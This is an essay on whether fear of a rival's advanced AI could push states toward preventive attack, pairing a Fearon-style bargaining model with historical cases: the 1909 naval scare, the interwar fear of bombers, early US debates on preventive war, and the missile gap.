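# Fear of Advanced AI as a Cause of Conflict Between States: The Policy Debate, Its Historical Precedents and the Evidence

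## How fear of a technology can lead to conflict

A technology scare is a period in which the public or officials believe that a rival's technical advance threatens their country, whether or not the belief is correct. Battleships, bombers and nuclear missiles each caused one, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest cause. People with such fears have cited them to argue for arms programmes and for coercive action, which includes export bans, sanctions, sabotage, cyberattacks, threats and military strikes. Others have answered that the fear is itself dangerous, because a frightened government may start the war it hoped to avoid. Most of the ideas in this debate come from scholars of international relations who wrote about railways, fleets and missiles.

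### Two fears and the words for them

Some people fear that a rival state will gain power through AI, while others fear that AI will escape human control, whoever builds it. A government worried mainly about its rival has reason to build faster, avoid regulating its companies and keep advanced chips from the rival. If it is worried mainly about losing control of AI, it has reason to slow down, test more and persuade the rival to do the same, which means telling the rival something about its own AI systems.

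The two fears clash in arguments over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, in which he warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. The paper argues that once policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, the case against meaningful regulation becomes almost irresistible. People who fear losing control of AI would see deregulation as the removal of a safeguard. Yet either fear can lead people to want to stop a foreign laboratory by force, whether they expect it to lose control of its AI or to succeed. The two groups differ in whether they would feel safe if their own country developed advanced AI first.

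How alarming a rival's progress looks also depends on what kind of AI the rival is building. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but not everyone uses the terms this way. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also count systems that exceed human performance as AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls a system superintelligent if it does thousands of things as well as people, even if it does only some of them dramatically better. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial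 Intelligence* (2025) holds that nobody knows how to define AGI. A forecast that a rival will have AGI in three years is therefore hard to assess unless the forecaster defines the term.

Strategists most fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, including by overcoming their nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that sufficiently advanced AI would create such an advantage by yielding new weapons, and perhaps cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. If AI also sped up its own improvement, being a few months ahead might be enough to gain this advantage.

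*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a lead in AI would let one state dominate others. A very advanced system might dominate a rival equipped with today's AI but not a rival one step behind, so the lead would have to be large and gained quickly. Whether that is possible depends on how much each gain in capability makes the next one easier. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires a series of demanding technical conditions to hold. But they point out that a foreign government might act on the threat it perceives, even if the advantage turned out to be impossible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that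 whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival that is not about to strike from becoming more dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Writers on AI often blur the two. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses "pre-emptive war" for a war to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, which would be preventive. The distinction matters because a government considering a pre-emptive attack needs evidence of what its rival's forces are doing now, whereas one considering a preventive attack relies on a forecast, perhaps of a technology that nobody has built.

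The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains pre-emption with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. States face the same problem when attacking first improves the odds of winning. If the gain in those odds exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, then under any settlement at least one side would do better by launching a surprise attack.

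Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about that advantage, they did not conclude that someone would inevitably attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

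### From private worry to public policy

A period of arming usually precedes an attack, and the standard account of it is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safe make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reproduces a British memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, a region on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build, which would have given both the same security at no cost.

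Jervis also stresses that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Americans who debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how vulnerable a Soviet lead would make them. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive such a lead, while its advocates held that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

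Claims like that one may be threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater or more certain than the available evidence warrants. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighters over its military parades again and again so that foreign observers would overcount them. An attaché who was deceived but reported his doubts along with the count would not have inflated the threat, whereas a politician who left out those doubts and presented the count as proven would have. Whether a warning is inflated depends on the evidence available at the time, so one that proves wrong was not necessarily inflated, and one that proves right by luck may have been.

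Securitisation is the process by which a speaker persuades an audience that an issue is a matter of survival and so justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, they regard such a claim as an act in itself, like making a bet or naming a ship. But securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) cites visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a case in which the audience did. It predicts more resistance where people can compare an abstract warning with their own experience of a technology, as users of ordinary commercial AI can.

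A securitised threat may be real, so calling a threat securitised does not mean that it has been inflated. Countries also differ in how they respond to a threat they have accepted. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that each works through its own institutions. China treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive, state-centred regulation.

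### The commitment problem

None of this yet explains why states go to war. Fearon criticizes the usual account of the security dilemma for leaving out bargaining. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments heading for war should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what prevents them from reaching one.

Secrecy is one obstacle, since states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do and have reasons to mislead them. Delaney thinks AI makes this worse, because satellite images can reveal the size of a data centre but not the capability of the model running inside it. Fearon's other main obstacle, which can arise even without secrecy, is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

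In a small model of how this fear can lead to war, two states, one declining and one rising, divide a stake of size 1 in every period. A war gives the winner the whole stake for good. The declining state has a chance p of winning now and a smaller chance q of winning later. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by a and the rising state's by b, both as shares of the whole stake. The future has weight d, between 0 and 1, and the present period has weight 1 − d. Fighting now is therefore worth p − a to the declining state.

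What could the rising state offer instead? At most it can hand over the entire stake today, which is worth 1 − d. Its promises about later periods have a ceiling, because by then it could fight and expect 1 − q − b, and it will not settle for less. The most it can credibly leave the other side is the remainder, q + b. The declining state prefers war when

p − a > (1 − d) + d(q + b).

This way of fixing the ceiling follows Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, who generalised Fearon's argument.

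Suppose that p is 0.6, q is 0.2, both costs are 0.1 and d is 0.9. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state, and the best available peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so it attacks. War today would be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rising state, so both states would do better than fighting under any permanent division that gave the declining state between 0.5 and 0.7. But the rising state cannot commit to such a division, because once it is stronger it can get 0.7 by force and will not leave its rival more than 0.3. In Powell's terms, war comes when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. Here the shift is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.33, and the saving is 0.2.

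Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, and that it need not expect to be attacked. Similarly, a government could contemplate a strike over AI without believing that its rival plans an invasion, if it believes the rival will soon be able to dictate terms. Delaney reasons this way about superintelligence, as do the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project.

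The example so far assumes that the shift in power is certain, which it seldom is with a new technology. If the rival's project fails, the declining state's odds stay at 0.6, and by the same reasoning as before, peace could be worth up to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Let r be the probability the declining state assigns to the technology working. Peace is then worth 0.37r + 0.7(1 − r), which drops below 0.5 once r passes 0.2/0.33, or about 61%. (If the rival makes today's full concession whether or not the technology later fails, peace after a failure is worth 0.73, and the threshold rises to about 64%.) Threat inflation could therefore do real damage. An official who puts the chance of success at 50% should keep the peace, but if that official is persuaded that the chance is 70%, attack becomes the better choice, even though the rival's project has not changed.

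The costs of war matter just as much. If the prospect of nuclear retaliation raises a from 0.1 to 0.4, as it might, war is worth only 0.2. Peace is worth at least 0.37 even if the technology is certain to work, so no degree of confidence in the forecast justifies an attack. If nuclear war would hurt the rising state as badly, making b 0.4 as well, that state can credibly offer more, and peace is worth 0.64.

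That reassuring result depends on two assumptions, and both are open to challenge.

The formula assumes that the declining state gets the best deal its rival could credibly offer. Fearon's own version gives all the bargaining power to the rising state, which later leaves the declining state only what it could get by fighting, q − a. With the original numbers, peace is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With a at 0.4, q − a is negative, so the declining state would later give up everything rather than fight. Peace gives it the whole stake today and nothing afterwards, a total of 0.1, so it still does better by going to war, which is worth 0.2. Fear of nuclear war discourages the declining state from attacking now, but it also weakens that state's position in every later negotiation. In this version, the costs of war have to exceed half the stake before the declining state prefers peace.

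The other assumption is that AI would shift the odds without ending deterrence. A decisive strategic advantage would push q close to zero, and b with it, since the dominant state could fight with few losses. Peace would again be worth 0.1, and war would be the better choice even with a at 0.4, provided that the declining state was more than about 83% sure its rival would gain such an advantage. Delaney puts the chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%, which could be above or below that threshold. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was under 10%, well below it. The model's figures are illustrative, so 83% is not an estimate of the real threshold, but it suggests that a rational attacker would need to be very confident when the target has nuclear weapons.

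*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a related threshold for a nuclear first strike. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the attempt fails and I is the fixed cost of striking. If I is zero, a strike with a 10% chance of success makes sense only for a prize worth more than nine times the damage. The paper finds no similar restraint in a race to AGI, arguing that the first state to attain AGI under its own control would dominate the other completely. This argument assumes that AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage, and it describes the situation after one state has won. Before then, a state considering bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would still have to take nuclear retaliation into account.

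The model also treats each state as a single, rational, risk-neutral decision-maker, and both states agree on the odds and the costs. Power shifts once, in a single step. Victory settles the matter permanently, whereas a raid on a data centre might only delay the rival and would then be worth less than p − a. Motives never change in the model, though Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may expect American aims to grow more aggressive as the United States nears dominance. The rising state also cannot limit its own growth. Fearon suggests that a rising state that could reliably give up some of its new strength might do so to avoid being attacked. He has since written on AGI itself in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

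### What it takes to show that fear caused a conflict

The model shows that a fear of this kind could make attack rational. Showing that fear of a technology caused a particular conflict requires historical evidence for four causal links.

1. Somebody who mattered held the fear. Speeches are weak evidence for this, because an official who wants a bigger budget has reason to sound afraid. Private papers, and decisions that cost the speaker something, are better.
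2. The fear changed policy. A government may have wanted the ships or the export ban already and found the scare convenient.
3. The rival saw the change and answered it. A secret programme cannot provoke anyone until it leaks, and a rival may be arming for reasons of its own.
4. The answer raised the risk of violence. Arming can also deter, and a worried rival may propose talks. For AI, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests one route: a race would speed up military AI and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, perhaps to the point where a state that was losing ground let machines decide on a nuclear launch. The article concedes that machines might make such decisions more rationally.

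Even in a case with all four links, fear may only reflect a real shift in power that is the actual cause of the war. In Fearon's model, both sides judge the balance of power correctly and still fight. Officials in such a war would be afraid and would say so in their letters, but a calm government with the same information would also have attacked. Fear is a separate cause only where the belief r departs from what the evidence supports, or where alarm leads people to underestimate how much a war would harm them. The most useful cases for distinguishing the two explanations are those in which fear and power changed independently, such as a scare over weapons the rival did not have or a real advance that alarmed nobody.

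## Battleships and bombers, 1889 to 1939

In 1909 many Britons feared that the German navy would soon overtake their own. In the 1930s many feared that German bombers would kill hundreds of thousands of people in British cities within weeks. Both forecasts were badly wrong, which helps separate the effects of fear from those of a real shift in power. The naval scare led Britain to build battleships, while the fear of bombing led it to build air defences and, according to some historians, to give way to Hitler at Munich. Britain did not attack first in either case, though German leaders before 1914 spent years worrying that it would.

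### The scare of 1909

In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have more battleships than the next two naval powers combined. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, was so much better than earlier battleships that people began to compare navies by counting "dreadnoughts", meaning ships like her and the new battle cruisers. Britain's large stock of older ships then counted for less, and a rival that built quickly could hope to catch up. A German law of 1908 called for Germany to build dreadnoughts at a rate of four a year for the next four years.

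The historian Matthew Seligmann reconstructs what the Admiralty knew in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Herbert Heath, reported that German yards already had contracts for two battleships, about six months earlier than usual. The Admiralty turned for confirmation to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now a senior manager at the arms maker Vickers. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to admit him, Dawson walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made most of the German navy's heavy guns, was buying about as much nickel for half a year as the main British arms firms together used in a full year.

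Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so Krupp's capacity limited how fast Germany could build battleships. Attachés had watched Krupp's works expand for years. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, concluded that Germany would be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had estimated that Britain could lay down at most six a year.

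On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. According to Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), he said Britain would have 16 dreadnoughts in 1911, when Germany might have 13. If Germany also brought forward its next four ships, it would have 17 by April 1912. McKenna therefore asked for four ships at once and the power to order four more, which would give Britain 20. Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, gave higher German totals, which The Spectator (1909) reported that week.

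| Source of the figure | Date in question | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|
| McKenna | during 1911 | 13 |
| McKenna, if Germany hurried four more ships | April 1912 | 17 |
| A Sea Lord, in a private letter | April 1912 | 17, possibly 21 |
| Balfour | July 1912 | 21, possibly 25 |
| German government | end of 1912 | no more than 13 before then |
| Ships Germany had | spring 1912 | 10 |

The German government's statement, which an MP cited in Hansard that August, came closest to the truth. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted at the end of March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done this to get a better price and still expected the ships three years after the official contract date of 1 April. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1910) lists 8 April 1912 as the official completion date for both ships, and neither entered service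 early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to finish a large ship, partly because the navy made hasty design changes and armour plate often arrived late. The Admiralty knew a good deal about German factories but very little about these delays.

Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the danger to get money. Seligmann's best evidence against this is a private letter in which the Fourth Sea Lord gave the same alarming figures to a fellow officer he had no reason to mislead. McKenna, a former Treasury minister whom the prime minister had appointed to restrain naval spending, threatened to resign unless he got the ships.

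Sincere officials can still inflate a threat. In August 1908 Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, passed on to McKenna a report that the Germans might start a ship early because their yards were short of work. McKenna left this explanation out of his speech the following March, though it was close to the one Tirpitz later gave. He often said "may" and "if" in the speech, and The Spectator called the government's figures "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to go into them. But the Admiralty consistently put the worst interpretation on its reports. Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships early, and once the British had caught him out they stopped believing his completion dates, which were true. Fisher explained that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

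The opposition and much of the press demanded all eight ships at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Arms makers also contributed to the scare, though less than was popularly believed. In August 1909 H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, revealed in *The Times* that he had been informing the government about Krupp, which made it easy to believe that a contractor had started the scare. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty knew of Krupp's expansion before Mulliner wrote, and wanted confirmation from a disinterested source. Yet Dawson's firm also stood to gain from more British ships, and the Admiralty relied on him heavily, presumably because he had been a naval officer.

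In July 1909 McKenna confirmed the second four ships. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* shows that by then he was also citing new Italian and Austrian battleships. He also argued that Britain had already tried restraint, the option missing from the railway memorandum that Jervis discusses. In three years Britain had laid down eight large armoured ships and Germany eleven. The 1909 programme came to eight ships, up from two the year before, and Australia and New Zealand also each paid for a battle cruiser.

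The first two causal links therefore hold, because influential people were afraid and their fear changed policy. The change was smaller than the jump from two ships to eight suggests, since McKenna had at first asked for six. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes, with evident doubt, the revisionist view that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more than Germany did. That view is stronger for the years before 1906 than for 1909, by which time Russia had lost most of its fleet to Japan.

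The third link is weak. Germany had fixed its building rate by law before the scare, so the eight ships cannot explain that rate. Germany passed another navy law in 1912, but by then a crisis over Morocco had given Tirpitz a new argument.

### German fear of a British attack

In 1807 a British force bombarded Copenhagen and carried off the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. A century later many Germans feared that Britain would do the same to their fleet at Kiel. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) studies this fear. Such a strike would have been preventive, since the German fleet could not then have attacked Britain. Tirpitz expected his fleet to pass through a "danger zone" in which it would be large enough to alarm the British but too small to defend itself.

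Fisher gave the Germans reason to worry. According to the journalist J. A. Spender, Fisher told King Edward VII over dinner in late 1904 that British ships should go to Kiel and force the German fleet to come away with them without a fight. The king replied that Fisher must be mad. Lord Selborne, then First Lord, wrote to the prime minister that Fisher had been serious, but the Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack. Fisher may have wanted the story to spread, since he told it to Spender soon after they first met. Meanwhile, newspapers friendly to Fisher were calling for the destruction of the German fleet.

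On Christmas Day 1904 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, wrote privately that the Kaiser and the responsible military and naval authorities had believed a sudden British attack was coming. A few weeks later Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had been declared. The British press did not find the speech unusual. The Kaiser summoned the British ambassador and told him that Germany might have to mine the Elbe and enlarge its fleet. Balfour, then prime minister, thought the Germans "ludicrously sensitive". The German ambassador in London had already reported that the British "do not realise that we fear them."

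The fear changed German war plans. The Kaiser overruled the chief of the army staff, Count Schlieffen, and set aside troops to seize Denmark if war broke out with Britain, so that Germany could close the straits into the Baltic. The army and navy staffs acknowledged that this would violate Danish neutrality. The Kaiser also sought an alliance with Russia, which the Russian government soon abandoned. Yet the same sense of weakness helped persuade him to accept French demands at a conference over Morocco in early 1906, because neither his artillery nor his navy was ready for war.

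The evidence for the first two links is at least as good in the German case as in the British one. The third link is unusual because British ministers saw Germany's alarm but mostly refused to believe it was real. Fear of the Royal Navy had mixed effects on the risk of violence. It restrained Germany in one crisis but also led it to plan an invasion of Denmark in the next war.

The British came to fear a surprise attack too. Winston Churchill opposed the eight ships in 1909 but later took charge of the navy. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), he saw a German first strike as an "ever-present danger", though he did not believe in inevitable wars. Churchill could hold both views because Britain could respond to the danger by outbuilding Germany, which cost far less than a war. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany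 had 26.

### The naval race and the war of 1914

Those totals are one reason many historians think the race was over before the war. In 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Dirk Bönker argues that Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, that diplomats learned to work around it, and that it did not cause the decision for war. He ends his account in 1912, when the British minister Richard Haldane visited Berlin for talks on limiting the fleets. Tirpitz blocked any agreement acceptable to Britain, but he was losing the domestic argument over money, and the German army received large increases in 1912 and 1913.

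Bönker still thinks the naval race contributed indirectly to the war. It created distrust that left less room for diplomacy. Losing the race also fed a panic among Germany's elites about their country's decline, and he calls that panic a necessary condition for German brinkmanship in July 1914. This is a large claim, and it concerns a different fear from the one that swept Britain in 1909, since the Germans who thought they had lost the race were right.

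David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996) and David Herrmann's *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996) both treat the land arms race as more dangerous than the naval one by 1914. German generals expected Russia's planned army expansion to leave them much worse off by about 1917, and some preferred to fight before then. This is the preventive motive in Fearon's model, and the Russian programme behind it was real. The generals would have had the same reason to want war in 1914 even if Britain had never panicked over battleships. Without that panic, Britain might have distrusted Germany less, but it is hard to say how much that would have mattered once Germany invaded Belgium.

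### The bomber

The British had a remedy for the threat from battleships, but in a House of Commons speech on 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and leading member of the government, told the public that they had none against aircraft. He said that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. Baldwin was arguing for disarmament. In 1933 Britain proposed an international ban on bombing, but weakened the proposal by exempting the policing of remote regions, where its own air force bombed rebels.

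Official forecasts made the danger look even worse. According to Richard Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), part of the official history of the Second World War, planners in the late 1930s assumed about 50 casualties per ton of bombs, a third of them deaths. At that rate, an attack of 600 tons a day for 60 days would cause 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths. The ratio came mainly from a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Over the whole First World War, some 300 tons of German bombs killed about 1,400 people in Britain, or roughly five per ton, less than a third of the death rate the planners assumed.

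The Blitz began in September 1940 and killed about 13,000 civilians in its first two months. Over eight months it killed some 43,000, about one for every ton of bombs dropped. People had shelters by then, and the Germans never dropped as many tons a day as the planners had feared. The planners had little experience of bombing to draw on, but they based their forecast on the deadliest part of it, so the charge of threat inflation is easier to sustain against them than against the Admiralty in 1909.

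Germany encouraged the fear. In March 1935 Hitler told visiting British ministers that his air force already equalled Britain's, which was untrue. Britain sped up its own expansion, at first mainly with bombers, hoping to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The fear also led scientists to look for the defence that Baldwin had said did not exist. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft in flight, and Britain began building a chain of radar stations along its coast. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, shifted priority from bombers to fighters, partly because fighters were cheaper.

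This work was far from finished in September 1938, when Hitler threatened to seize the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Londoners dug trenches in the parks, and the authorities handed out millions of gas masks. On 24 September the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his Cabinet that he had flown up the Thames that morning and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He concluded that Britain was in no position to fight a war now to prevent one later. Six days later he signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler the borderlands.

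Historians disagree about how much the fear of air attack influenced British policy. Uri Bialer (1980), in *The Shadow of the Bomber*, argues that it was a powerful influence throughout the decade. R. A. C. Parker (1993), in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, puts more weight on Chamberlain's own convictions and his rejection of alternatives. The timing favours Parker, because in March 1938, before the flight over London, Chamberlain had written to his sister that nothing Britain or France could do would save Czechoslovakia from being overrun, a judgement about armies and geography. The flight may have hardened a decision he had largely made, or given him an argument to use with wavering colleagues.

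In *The Change in the European Balance of Power, 1938–1939*, Williamson Murray (1984) argues that the German air force could not have mounted a serious bombing campaign against Britain in 1938. Germany did not yet hold the bases in France and the Low Countries from which it later attacked, and the air force's own commanders doubted they could do Britain decisive harm. If Murray is right, the danger of bombing that Chamberlain's Cabinet weighed that autumn was slight.

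The first two links are therefore strong for air defence and disputed for Munich. The third is clear, since Hitler saw that Britain wanted to avoid war and took what it offered. The fourth is mixed, because fear of bombing made Britain less likely to go to war in 1938 but may have made Hitler bolder. According to notes of a meeting in August 1939, he told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were worms.

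In Fearon's model, the two British scares affected different variables. In 1909, people feared that Britain would do worse in a later war. Some called for an early attack, but ministers could restore Britain's naval lead by buying ships. The fear of the bomber raised the expected damage from any war, even one that Britain won, so it discouraged an early attack and made concessions seem less harmful by comparison.

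Fear of the bomber alone did not keep Britain out of war in 1938. The casualty forecasts were no lower in September 1939, when the government evacuated about 1.5 million people, most of them children, from the cities and still declared war. By then Britain had more modern fighters and a working radar chain, and Hitler had broken the Munich agreement by marching into Prague.

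## Preventive war, the missile gap and the 1983 war scare

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected the Soviet Union to build some within a few years. By Fearon's reasoning, the Americans had a strong incentive to attack while their advantage lasted. Some officers, politicians and scholars urged an attack, but Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower refused. This is the clearest case of a government foreseeing a large shift in power against it and not going to war.

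### The case for attacking the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project during the war, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country except a firm ally make atomic weapons. If another country tried, he wanted the United States to destroy its capacity to make them. Governments later applied this idea to smaller states. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, called for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

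Inside the armed forces, the argument grew out of theories of air power. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) explains that officers saw no complete defence against bombers, so it seemed logical to destroy them on the ground. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the official study of the air campaign against Japan, wrote that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Under this definition, destroying that force early would count as defence rather than a preventive attack, because the rival started the war when it began to arm.

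A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion in December 1947. It warned that atomic bombs, used with chemical and biological weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface", and it wanted the country to revise its idea of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, noting that such a change was for the president to decide. Gentile calls all these proposals preventive. The board wrote mainly about forestalling a surprise attack, which is closer to pre-emption, whereas Anderson required no sign that an attack was coming.

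The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a Boston speech that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." The State Department disowned the speech. When Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, then recommended preventive war in an interview, the head of the air force removed him from his post. Truman told the public on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war. He later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace.

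Officials had already examined the idea in secret. In early 1950, Paul Nitze's staff at the State Department wrote NSC 68, a review of strategy. It estimated that the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. NSC 68 advised against striking first because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, the Red Army could still overrun much of Europe, and many Americans would find such a war repugnant. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead.

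The planners shared its doubts about the bomb. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, considered an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, the report predicted that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but have no appreciable effect on the public's will to fight, and warned that the bombing might unite the population.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that American officials took preventive war far more seriously than their public statements suggest. Trachtenberg argues that the shifting military balance also influenced policy short of general war. In the winter of 1950, American leaders felt too weak to risk widening the war in Korea, but by 1953, after two years of rearmament, they were more willing to threaten to widen it.

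Eisenhower privately considered the argument. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship. Americans would then have to ask, he wrote, whether they owed it to future generations to start a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate." In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this violated the nation's principles. Later that year Eisenhower approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war.

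He had given his reasons to a meeting of senior officers in June. He asked them what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without government or communications, "just an area of starvation and disaster."

In terms of Fearon's model, the bomb seemed to give the United States good odds of winning, but the Harmon Report lowered that estimate, and the likely loss of Western Europe added to the expected harm from war. By 1954 hydrogen bombs had made it easier to destroy the Soviet Union but much harder to imagine benefiting from it. Peace also looked tolerable, since the United States could keep enlarging its arsenal and did not expect to have to accept Soviet terms. Moral objections also weighed against preventive war, so it is hard to tell whether they or these calculations would have been enough alone to rule it out. Gentile emphasises the ideal that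 America should never throw the first punch, but Eisenhower's letter suggests that he, at least, was prepared to question that ideal if the arms race became unbearable.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach its target in about half an hour. In the 1950s the United States relied on bombers for deterrence, most of them parked at a few dozen bases, and strategists worried that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy them in one surprise attack. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans have since used the name for other technological shocks, including some in AI.

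Earlier that year Eisenhower had asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer and foundation executive, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The committee widened its task and reported in November. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might have enough ICBMs to cripple the American bomber force, and it proposed raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Nitze helped write this report too. Eisenhower rejected most of the shelter programme and kept the report secret, but newspapers published its conclusions within weeks.

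By then politicians were speaking of a "missile gap". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a formerly secret history written for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compares the forecast in an American intelligence estimate approved in February 1960 with what the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers that existed | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
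|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was unwieldy and needed an enormous launch site, so the Soviet government decided to deploy very few and wait for better models. American analysts saw it testing the missile repeatedly and assumed it would deploy many.

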